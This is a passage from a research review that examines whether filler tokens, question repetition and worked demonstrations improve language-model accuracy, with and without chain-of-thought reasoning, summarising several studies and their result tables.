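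Suppose a model has 40 layers. Adding 100 filler tokens adds 4,000 layer computations, but no result can depend on more than 40 of them in sequence, because each step has to happen in a higher layer than the last. The filler tokens therefore only let the model do more computation in parallel.

Written reasoning doesn't have this limit because the model chooses each token at the top of the stack and reads it in again at the bottom, where the next pass can build on it. With 100 written tokens before the answer, up to 4,040 layer computations can run in sequence. Dots can't provide this serial computation, even if the model writes them itself, because a dot carries no result back to the bottom of the stack.

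Some problems have parts that a model can compute in parallel. To work out (17 × 6) − (23 × 4), for example, it could calculate the two products at different filler tokens and subtract one from the other in a later layer. Finding the final order of five cups after a long series of swaps is harder to do in parallel. The obvious method is to follow the swaps one by one, and nobody knows a method that takes a fixed number of parallel steps however long the series is.

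A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a complexity class called TC⁰, as Pfau and colleagues explain. Roughly, these are problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, if its size grows at most polynomially with that length. Filler makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so a model with a polynomial number of filler tokens is still limited to TC⁰. A long enough chain of thought can let the model solve problems outside TC⁰. Under a standard conjecture, the cup problem is outside TC⁰, and so is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

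These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't show that filler is useless for a problem of ordinary length, since 40 layers may be enough for all the serial steps the problem requires. They also don't rule out that filler helps within TC⁰, particularly with problems that require checking many combinations, because the model could use each filler token to check a different one.

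Pfau and colleagues tested this with a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of digit strings and has to say whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three strings work because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. The researchers trained small four-layer models from scratch on 10 million such puzzles. On lists of 12 strings, models that answered at once reached 66%, which was close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as long. Models with dots before the answer reached 100%. Both kinds of model could solve lists of six strings, so the dots helped only when the problem was too big for a single pass.

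In a second task, involving pairs of strings in a simple code, accuracy was 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a chain of thought. Filler therefore produced about 90% of the gain from a chain of thought.

The models learned to use the dots only when they also trained on written solutions whose steps could be computed in parallel. These solutions, which made up half of the training examples, listed the sums of all pairs. With training on dots alone, accuracy was about 71% on lists of 14 strings. Training on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't help the models use dots either. Most written reasoning has such dependent steps, which is why Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler.

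Later work sought better ways to train models to use such tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) traces the approach to "pause" tokens, which Goyal and colleagues introduced to give a model more time before it answers. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can learn to use filler inside fixed memory blocks as a workspace. Models also began to benefit from filler without being trained to use it.

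### Newer models do benefit from filler

The most detailed evidence comes from *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats...* (Greenblatt, 2025). The main experiment used 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest, and most of the rest came from Hungarian high-school contests. Older and better-known collections were unsuitable because Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of their problems without reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggested that it had memorized them.

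Each prompt contained ten demonstrations and an instruction to give only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", which left no natural place for reasoning. This was not possible with other models, so their prompts ended with "Answer:". The filler condition added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, and the repeat condition stated the problem five times. Every condition used the same problems, and Greenblatt compared the results with paired t-tests.

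| Model | Immediate answer | With filler | With repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7%* | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | 24.8%* | 25.6%* |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4%* | 20.3%* |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4%* | 19.1%* |
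| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 10.6%* | 11.4%* |

\* Not significantly different from an immediate answer at the 5% level.

Filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points over immediate answers, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0000004). With up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, the model solved 90.6% of the problems, a gain of 45.4 points over the same baseline. Filler's gain was about 13% of the gain from reasoning, and repeats gave about the same share.

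Many models did not benefit. Filler significantly raised accuracy for 8 of the 17 models tested with it, and repeats did so for 14 of 21. The earliest model with a clear gain was Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, whose accuracy rose from 19.2% to 21.9% with repeats. A model's accuracy without filler or repeats only partly predicted whether it would benefit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 20.9% and gained 5.2 points from repeats, while Haiku 4.5 started higher and gained almost nothing.

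More filler helped only up to a point. Opus 4.5 scored 49.0% when the filler was a count to 30, 51.5% with a count to 1,000 and 50.2% with a count to 3,000. Stating the problem twice gave two-thirds of the gain from stating it five times.

Greenblatt also tested generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. The gains were larger there, with Opus 4.5 rising from 46.8% to 58.7% with filler and 59.8% with repeats. However, Gemini 3 Pro gained 15 points with repeats but lost 21 with filler, although filler had helped it on the competition problems. The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, so better arithmetic might explain the whole effect. Greenblatt's results don't settle whether it does.

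The original prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. A reader commented that this explanation might have helped by signaling that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt then tested other prompts with Opus 4.5. The model scored 51.1% with the original explanation, 50.4% with no explanation, and 51.1% when the prompt described the filler as a distraction. When the prompt promised filler but contained none, the model scored 45.8%, almost the same as its baseline without filler. The gain evidently came from the extra tokens rather than the promise of them. The content of the filler also mattered little, since Opus 4.5 reached 50% with dots and 51% with lorem ipsum placeholder text.

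### Why the gain depends on the task and the model

Two studies from July 2026 extended these tests. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested open-weight models on short problems with clear intermediate steps, such as adding the atomic numbers of two elements. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on nested arithmetic like Greenblatt's and on multiplying four-digit numbers, with 1,000 problems per task. The table shows some of their results.

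| Study | Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Sum of two recalled facts | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2 | Sum of two recalled facts | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% |
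| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | Multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Qwen3 235B | Nested arithmetic | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Qwen3 235B | Multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The results for Opus 4.5 on nested arithmetic closely match Greenblatt's. In other cases, the effect ranges from none to a doubling of accuracy, and several differences between the experiments help explain this variation.

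The task is one factor. The largest gains came from systems of equations such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?" Solving this takes only a few steps. First, da is 2 × 51 − 21 = 81, and then the answer is 3 × 81 − 79 = 164. The steps depend on one another, but there are few enough to fit within a large model's layers. Nested arithmetic with up to seven operations on two-digit numbers is more demanding, and most of the open-weight models that Baherwani and colleagues tested on it started below 25% and showed no significant gain.

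The kind of filler also matters, and its effect depends on the demonstrations. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds on Qwen3 235B, including counting, lists of animals and digits of pi. The kinds that hurt multiplication most in a zero-shot prompt helped most with five or ten demonstrations. Counting was a poor choice for this model, so the model's row in the table doesn't show that filler can never help it. On a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, all 17 kinds raised accuracy. For DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues found that dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well for adding a number to one recalled fact. All three raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%, while scrambled sequences did roughly 10 points worse.

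Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to computation. Qwen3.5-397B scored about 90% on multiplication without filler but close to 0% after lists of animals, fruits or colors, because it produced long outputs instead of short answers. Something similar may explain why Gemini 3 Pro did much worse with filler in Greenblatt's arithmetic test, though Greenblatt didn't investigate the cause.

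The reported gains could also include unwanted reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, by far the largest gain Baherwani and colleagues measured. But Anthropic doesn't let users write the start of that model's answer, and the researchers warn that this may have distorted the result. GPT-5.5, which has the same restriction, scored 99.8% without filler, so it had almost no room to improve. The experiment can no longer be run in this form on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, because users can't switch their reasoning off.

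If models use filler for computation, it should help only after the question, because a transformer can't look ahead to process a question that comes later. Brauer and colleagues found that filler didn't help before the question and had to come between the question and the answer. They also showed that a model can produce its own filler. Kimi K2.5 followed an instruction to do so in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with counting to 25.

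Baherwani and colleagues report one result that doesn't fit this account. When they blocked the filler tokens from drawing on anything before them, including the question, filler still improved accuracy on multiplication with a zero-shot prompt. The filler couldn't have been processing the question, so it must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing what the answer token attends to. The researchers therefore don't attribute the whole gain to extra computation.

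That caution applies even more to small models. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, added spaces, dots, dashes and other characters to prompts for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained the most, up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, whereas the weakest models in Greenblatt's tests gained the least. The 12.4-point gain is the best result from many combinations of character and length, so it probably overstates the typical effect. The prompts also had no demonstrations, so the added characters may have helped a weak model handle the format. With more than 1,024 added tokens, accuracy almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, about the same as guessing among four options.

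Training has not made the benefit more reliable so far. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3 235B for correct answers after filler. The model came to strongly favor certain kinds of filler, such as the NATO alphabet, but gained no lasting advantage over answering without filler. Fine-tuning on examples didn't produce a lasting advantage either.

### Repeating the question

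Repeating a question also adds tokens, but these tokens have relevant content. When a model first processes "the cafeteria had 23 apples", the question itself hasn't appeared yet. When it processes the second copy, it can use the whole of the first to interpret every word. Repetition therefore provides both extra computation and a better-informed reading, and comparing it with filler gives an idea of how much each contributes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two were equally effective on competition problems, so the second reading seems to have added little beyond the extra computation. Qwen3 235B gained 4.2 points from repeats and only 1.1 from filler, so the content probably mattered for that model.

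Leviathan and colleagues found a stronger contrast between repeating the prompt and adding filler. In tests run in February and March 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, repeating the prompt widely improved accuracy, but adding the same length of dots did not. This doesn't contradict the later findings on filler. Several of the models were of a kind that gained nothing from filler in Greenblatt's tests, and many of the questions tested knowledge rather than calculation. The padding was also short, since it only matched the length of the prompt.

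Repeating the prompt helped most when its original order made the task harder. With multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger if the options came before the question, because the model had first processed the options without the question as context. In a task where a list of 50 names came before a request for the 25th, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Repetition generally didn't delay the answer, because models process a prompt's tokens in parallel.

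### Does repetition still help when the model reasons?

Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the question significantly improved results far less often when the models reasoned (5 of 28 tests) than when they didn't (47 of 70). They suggested that a second copy may be redundant when the chain of thought already restates the question, but differences in the tests and in how much room the models had to improve could also have lowered the count.

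The 70 tests without reasoning included 14 on list tasks that the researchers had designed to show the benefits of repetition, and 21 in which the answer options came before the question. Even if repetition won all 14 list tests, it won 33 of the other 56 (59%). That is far more than the 5 of 28 (18%) it won with reasoning, so the choice of tasks can explain only part of the difference.

Headroom, the share of questions a model still gets wrong, could explain more of the difference. Suppose that repetition removes 10% of a model's mistakes whether or not it reasons, and that a benchmark has 1,319 questions, like GSM8K. A model that gets 40% right with direct answers would gain 6 points, or about 79 questions, which a McNemar test would easily detect. A model that gets 95% right with a chain of thought would gain half a point, or about 7 questions, which the test would usually miss. Repetition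 would then be counted as a win without reasoning and a tie with it, even though it removed the same share of mistakes in both cases.

An older study, *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), lets us calculate directly whether the gains add. It added "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question to the prompt, and reported accuracy for direct answers and chain of thought, each with and without re-reading. On GSM8K, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored as follows.

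| | Question once | Question twice | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.5% | 24.8% | 5.3 points | 6.6% |
| Chain of thought | 59.0% | 61.6% | 2.7 points | 6.5% |

Re-reading's gain in percentage points is half as large when the model reasons, an interaction of −2.7 points. There is no interaction when the gain is measured as a share of mistakes, because re-reading removes about one mistake in 15 with or without reasoning. The −2.7 is also uncertain, since its standard error would be about 2.5 points if each condition used separate questions. Comparing results on the same questions would probably reduce that error, but the published averages don't allow the calculation.

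The next table gives simple averages over seven arithmetic benchmarks, calculated from the study's results. All the models date from 2022 or 2023, so the figures don't describe current models, but the study's design is a more direct test of the question than the later win counts.

| Model | Gain with direct answers | Gain with chain of thought | Interaction | Share of headroom, direct | Share of headroom, chain of thought |
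|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, zero-shot | 3.8 points | 2.2 points | −1.6 points | 10% | 12% |
| text-davinci-003, few-shot | 2.5 points | 0.8 points | −1.6 points | 7% | 6% |
| Llama-2-70B, zero-shot | 3.1 points | 2.6 points | −0.4 points | 9% | 9% |
| Llama-2-13B, zero-shot | 0.8 points | 2.8 points | +2.0 points | 3% | 6% |

For the two larger models, the gains from re-reading and chain of thought overlap somewhat in percentage points, but hardly at all as a share of the room left for improvement. Individual results vary a lot around these averages. Llama-2-70B gained 9 points from re-reading with a chain of thought on one benchmark and lost almost 5 on another. On two symbolic tasks involving dates and coin flips, text-davinci-003 gained more from re-reading with a chain of thought (5.3 points) than without one (1.9).

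The study also tested ChatGPT, which scored higher on six of the seven arithmetic benchmarks when it wasn't asked to reason. Xu and colleagues noticed that it often wrote out its steps anyway. Since both conditions then contained reasoning, comparing them shows little about what re-reading does without written reasoning.

These results suggest that a second copy of the question is only partly redundant when the chain of thought already restates it. Xu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's reasoning contained more of the question's words and phrases after re-reading, so the extra copy apparently led the model to use the question more closely while it reasoned. Re-reading raised accuracy on GSM8K by 1.8 points with a single chain of thought and by 1.1 points with a vote over ten.

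Repeating the question raised ChatGPT's chain-of-thought accuracy from 78.8% to 79.4%, and adding an instruction to read it again raised accuracy to 80.6%. Accuracy peaked at two or three copies of the question and then declined, partly because a model that has seen many copies may start repeating the question itself. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, however, Claude Opus 4.5 did as well with 40 copies as with five.

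### Filler combined with reasoning

The studies of filler don't show whether it adds to the gains from written reasoning. Greenblatt reported Opus 4.5's accuracy with neither technique, with filler alone and with reasoning alone, but not with both, so the interaction can't be calculated. There are two reasons to expect at most a small gain from combining them. A model that writes thousands of reasoning tokens already has plenty of extra positions to compute with, and counting to 300 would add relatively few. The model can also work through serial steps in writing, which filler doesn't allow.

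Even if the gains from filler and reasoning didn't overlap, the added gain from filler would be hard to detect. Filler removed about 11% of Opus 4.5's mistakes when the model answered immediately. If it removed the same share of the mistakes that remained with reasoning, accuracy would rise from 90.6% to 91.6%, about nine more correct answers out of 907. If adding filler changed whether the model was right on 4% of problems, detecting that gain 80% of the time would take about 3,100 problems, more than three times as many as Greenblatt used.

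## Do more demonstrations still help once the model reasons step by step?

A demonstration adds information as well as computation, whereas filler adds only computation. A worked example shows the task and the answer format, gives the model a procedure to copy, and suggests how much reasoning to write. Seeing the answer format could help even a model that already reasons in writing, because the instruction to think step by step doesn't specify the format a grader expects. The procedure helps only if the model wouldn't have found it alone.

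### What a demonstration can supply

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in demonstrations with random ones. Accuracy barely fell on classification and multiple-choice tasks across 12 models, including GPT-3, so the demonstrations were evidently not teaching the models which answer goes with which question. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations worked mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format.

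*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) applied the same idea to worked solutions. Invalid reasoning in the examples reduced accuracy only slightly, as long as the steps were relevant to the question and came in the right order. The models seem to have copied the outline of a procedure rather than its logic.

The clearest case of copying comes from Wei and colleagues, who asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name. When given worked solutions for two-word names, Google's largest PaLM model got nearly all new two-word names right. It also got some three- and four-word names right, on which answer-only examples failed. The researchers noted that the examples already contained a perfect solution, which the model only had to repeat with new letters.

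*The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) varied the length of the reasoning in the examples and kept everything else constant, to isolate its effect as a cue for how long to reason. Accuracy rose considerably with longer reasoning, even when it added no information, and fell with shorter reasoning, even when it kept the key information. This benefit depends on the chain of thought, because longer examples can encourage longer reasoning only if the model writes its reasoning out. Part of a gain credited to demonstrations may therefore come from extra output tokens.

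The extra computation that demonstrations add through their tokens is the least promising explanation for any gain from adding more of them. Demonstrations come before the question, and filler placed there didn't help in the tests by Brauer and colleagues. A direct test would be to replace every word of the demonstrations with a placeholder, which removes the content but keeps the extra tokens.

### From eight examples to hundreds

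Early work gave little reason to add more worked examples. Wei and colleagues reported that the gains from chain-of-thought prompting held up when they varied the number and order of the examples. On the same tasks, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* that one randomly chosen example did about as well as several. The examples were largely redundant because most of them worked for most questions. A single example that suited the question did significantly better than the usual set, so extra examples could even hurt performance.

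Once models could read longer prompts, researchers turned to many-shot prompting, which uses dozens or hundreds of demonstrations. According to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that many-shot prompting could compete with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. But most of what researchers knew about adding demonstrations came from tasks that need little reasoning, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic.

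*Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) had already reported that as Google's Gemini received more examples, its accuracy rose steadily on knowledge-intensive tasks but not on reasoning tasks, such as following seven objects through a series of swaps.

### A grading error that looked like a benefit

By 2025, many models wrote out their reasoning without being shown an example. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues asked whether worked demonstrations still helped such models solve math problems. They tested Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, plus a few others. In every prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

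On GSM8K, models consistently scored higher with demonstrations than without, but the way the testing software extracted answers skewed the comparison. It took the last number in a response as the answer, even if the model had boxed a different one. If a model boxed the correct 9 for the apples problem and then mentioned the original 23 apples, the software would mark it wrong. Demonstrations reduced such errors because their solutions ended with "So the answer is" and a number.

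When Cheng and colleagues set the grading software to read the boxed answer, zero-shot accuracy rose above all the few-shot results. That comparison was biased toward zero-shot prompting because they had regraded only the zero-shot answers. In later experiments they also corrected the grading of few-shot answers, and demonstrations still did not reliably improve strong models' accuracy.

To test which parts of an example mattered under the original grading, the researchers masked them in stages. They replaced the question with "xxx", then the question and the reasoning, and finally everything, including "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage. With everything masked, it returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level, so the extra tokens alone did not improve accuracy. Keeping only "So the answer is" still helped, probably because it led the models to put the answer where the grading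 software checked for it.

Using the corrected grading, Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations, including at random, by similarity and by complexity. In most cases, the demonstrations did no better than zero-shot prompting, and sometimes they did worse. Using fewer demonstrations didn't change this. The occasional gains on GSM8K were about 0.2 points, or three questions out of 1,319. On the harder MATH benchmark, nearly every few-shot prompt scored below zero-shot.

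Average accuracy can stay almost the same even when many individual answers change. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but it missed only 91 questions both times. Adding the demonstrations corrected 92 answers and made 91 correct answers wrong. The demonstrations might help with some questions and hurt with others, but any change to a prompt can also change the answers to borderline questions. Repeating the test with several sets of demonstrations would help distinguish these explanations.

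Demonstrations did help weaker and older models. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B all gained significantly, even with corrected grading. But models as small as Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more add nothing.

The standard examples might have been too easy for strong models, so the researchers also tried solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These generally worked better than the standard examples, but rarely better than no examples. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which scored higher on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than with no examples.

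Cheng and colleagues masked half of the tokens in the demonstrations, masked all of them, or shuffled the words. In most settings, this did not significantly lower the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models. The 72-billion-parameter model did as well with half the tokens masked as with intact examples, or slightly better. The researchers concluded that strong models largely ignore demonstrations. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because Llama's 183 changed answers show that examples can affect what a model writes without making it more accurate overall.

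Every prompt asked for reasoning, so the study can't show whether the same demonstrations would have helped direct answers. In tests by Ariel and colleagues, answer-only demonstrations did help on GSM8K when the model was forced to answer directly, which suggests that the gains overlap. But the two studies used different models and different kinds of demonstration, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't reliably measure that overlap.

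### Up to 128 worked examples

Eight examples may be too few to teach a strong model anything new. Chung and colleagues used up to 128 and compared ordinary models with models trained to reason. On classification tasks, ordinary models improved steadily as the number of examples grew. On mathematics and questions about detective novels, worked examples had unstable effects on ordinary models and often lowered their accuracy. Even a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy in some cases.

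The size of the effect varied. On the geometry problems in MATH, Qwen2.5-14B averaged, over five random orderings of the examples, 58.4% with 16 examples and 57.4% with 90. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8%, but its accuracy depended heavily on the order of the examples. With 32 examples, the standard deviation across orderings was 8 points.

Reasoning models mostly benefited from more demonstrations. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently on mathematics as the number of demonstrations grew. The table shows accuracy (%) for two other reasoning models.

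| Model | Task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 66.18 | 65.76 | 65.14 | 73.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 86.67 | 87.96 | 86.30 | 90.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | Detective novels | 75.97 | 74.03 | 70.78 | 72.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 75.99 | 74.74 | 75.37 | 75.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | Number theory | 89.63 | 91.11 | 88.56 | 91.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | Detective novels | 80.52 | 82.47 | 83.77 | 85.71 |

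Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 points on geometry, all of it between 64 and 128 examples. The MATH test set has 479 geometry questions, so the standard error of that gain would be about 3 points if the two conditions used separate questions. On number theory, Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment with new examples in five random orders, and Qwen3-14B's average rose steadily from 86.3% to 91.2%. But GPT-5.2 stayed flat on geometry, and Qwen3-14B lost accuracy on the detective novels.

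The researchers gave two of the models the same 128 demonstrations with the reasoning mode on and off to test whether the models needed their own reasoning to use the demonstrations.

| Model | Task | Reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 65.76% | 73.07% | 7.31 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 88.15% | 91.30% | 3.15 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Detective novels | 72.73% | 72.73% | 0 |
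| Qwen3-8B | Geometry | 62.63% | 67.01% | 4.38 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Number theory | 79.81% | 84.63% | 4.82 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Detective novels | 66.88% | 69.48% | 2.60 points |

Reasoning still helped in five of the six cases with 128 worked examples. But the paper doesn't report all the scores needed to tell whether the gains from reasoning and from extra examples add up. It gives Qwen3-14B's geometry accuracy for 16 and 128 examples with the reasoning mode on, but only for 128 with it off. If the missing score were 58.9%, the gains would add up exactly. If it were 65.8%, the extra examples would help only with reasoning on, and if it were 50%, they would help about 9 points less with reasoning on than with it off. The paper also gives no zero-shot scores, so it can't show that 128 examples are better than none.

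Even a complete two-by-two comparison of this kind would not test direct answers, because the demonstrations contain worked solutions that a model can imitate in its visible response when its reasoning mode is off. The table therefore probably compares long reasoning with short reasoning.

On geometry, going from 16 to 128 examples also cut Qwen3-14B's thinking tokens by 24%, so the examples partly replaced reasoning while still adding accuracy. The longer prompt can still cost more overall. Suppose each example has 400 tokens and the model writes 5,000 thinking tokens when given 16 examples. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the shorter reasoning would save 6 cents per question, while the 112 extra examples would cost 45 cents at full price or about 4.5 cents from the cache.

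### Did the models learn the procedures?

Chung and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn from the demonstrations how to solve problems. To test this, they kept every question and final answer but replaced all the worked solutions with the solution to the first example.

| Model | Solutions in the geometry examples | 16 examples | 128 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct for each question | 57.62% | 67.01% | 9.39 points |
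| Qwen3-8B | Copied from the first example | 57.62% | 65.76% | 8.14 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct for each question | 66.17% | 73.07% | 6.90 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Copied from the first example | 67.01% | 70.56% | 3.55 points |

With 128 examples, the models did better with matching solutions, which the researchers take as evidence of learning, but the differences were only 6 and 12 questions out of 479. Without matching solutions, Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain and Qwen3-14B kept half, so something else must have produced much of the benefit.

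Answer format is a plausible explanation. The study counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference after some normalization. GPT-5.2's score of about 75% on geometry seems low, since the older DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a sample from the same benchmark. The grader may have rejected correct answers written in a different notation. More examples could then raise the score by showing the expected notation, much as they did in the study by Cheng and colleagues. But this wouldn't explain why the model used fewer thinking tokens.

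The source of the examples also mattered. With 16 geometry examples, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23.6% with the benchmark's own solutions but 35.6% with solutions it had generated itself, even though the researchers had selected only those with wrong final answers. Increasing the number of self-generated examples to 90 added only half a point. Because their final answers were wrong, the advantage can't come from showing the model a correct procedure. Chung and colleagues suggest that models understand examples in their own style more easily. The examples may also have prompted the model to reason at a length that suited it.

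The order of the examples can matter as much as their number. The researchers arranged the examples so that each led smoothly to the next, as measured by an embedding model, which represents texts as points in space. With 16 examples, this raised GPT-5.2's geometry accuracy from 76.0% to 81.2%. With 128 examples ordered the same way, accuracy was only 76.0%.

### Why reports on reasoning models conflict

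The results of Cheng and Chung conflict less than they seem to. Both found that extra worked examples help ordinary recent models little on mathematics. Cheng and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write examples but did not test how reasoning models respond to them. Chung and colleagues tested reasoning models, but only with 16 or more examples.

That starting point matters because the first few examples may lower accuracy. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance and advises users to describe the problem without examples. It gives no figures for the decline. Chung and colleagues found that R1 improved as they added examples, but both findings could be true if the first few lower accuracy and later ones restore it.

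Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's warning in *From Harm to Help*, using five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each question, they retrieved similar problems with long solutions by R1 as examples. One example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and by 1 to 5% on GPQA Diamond. Three examples lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and by 4 to 8% on GPQA Diamond. AIME has only 30 problems, so its individual figures are imprecise, but accuracy fell for every model on both benchmarks.

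The models sometimes treated a similar example as if it were the same problem. One question allowed two occupied chairs side by side but not three in a row, and the model instead applied the example's stricter rule against any adjacent pair. Chung and colleagues also found that the most similar examples worked worse than dissimilar or unselected ones on reasoning tasks. The harm in *From Harm to Help* may therefore come partly from how the researchers chose the examples, and it might be smaller with short textbook solutions.

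The same researchers found a way to make examples useful. The model first compares the example with the new problem and extracts a general strategy, then solves the problem without seeing the example's solution. With this method and a round of self-correction, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 12 points higher on AIME 2025 than it did without examples. But the method also generates several additional texts per question, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the examples.

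Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion about demonstrations. Their 32-billion-parameter distilled model solved 10% of the AIME 2024 problems without examples, 57% with one and 43% with five. But 10% is an implausibly low baseline for this model, since R1, from which it was distilled, scored 79.8%. Ge and colleagues used a plain "Question" and "Answer" template and greedy decoding. Without examples, the model reconsidered its reasoning an average of 414 times per problem, which suggests it was stuck in loops. With five examples, it did so fewer than three times, so the examples apparently helped it stop reasoning and answer.

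Results from a smaller distilled model, the 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama, support this reading. Its prompt template had "User" and "Assistant" labels. Without demonstrations, it solved 37% of the AIME problems, far more than the larger model. Five demonstrations lowered its accuracy to 23% on AIME and also reduced it on three of the other five benchmarks. Demonstrations thus helped most where the basic setup had failed.

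Examples can also change how a model reasons without making it more accurate. *ReJump* (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 up to three example solutions from R1. The examples affected how the models checked and revised their work more than how they broke problems down, and accuracy on MATH-500 didn't improve consistently.

### Longer examples still help base models

Demonstrations remain useful for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. In a report on its own base model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex varied the length of the reasoning in its examples. Longer reasoning generally raised MATH-500 scores, though the effect varied by model. This agrees with the 2024 finding on step length and again suggests that examples influence how much a model writes.

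Yandex found that demonstrations could restrict how long a model reasoned on harder problems, so it tested those problems without examples. Its results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, show how much base models differ.

| Base model | One worked example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4% | 34.7% |

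The comparison is rough, because Yandex used greedy decoding with the example and sampling without it. Still, three models that were almost tied with an example were up to 26 points apart without one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another base model, scored 38.1% with an example, but its scores on Yandex's zero-shot reasoning tests were close to zero. Yandex trained its own model on long reasoning in a final stage, which may explain why it did better than the others when given no example.

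## Does self-consistency add to chain of thought, or depend on it?

Demonstrations can improve answers with or without chain of thought, but in theory voting adds nothing to greedy decoding when a model answers in a single token.

### Why the gain comes from the chains

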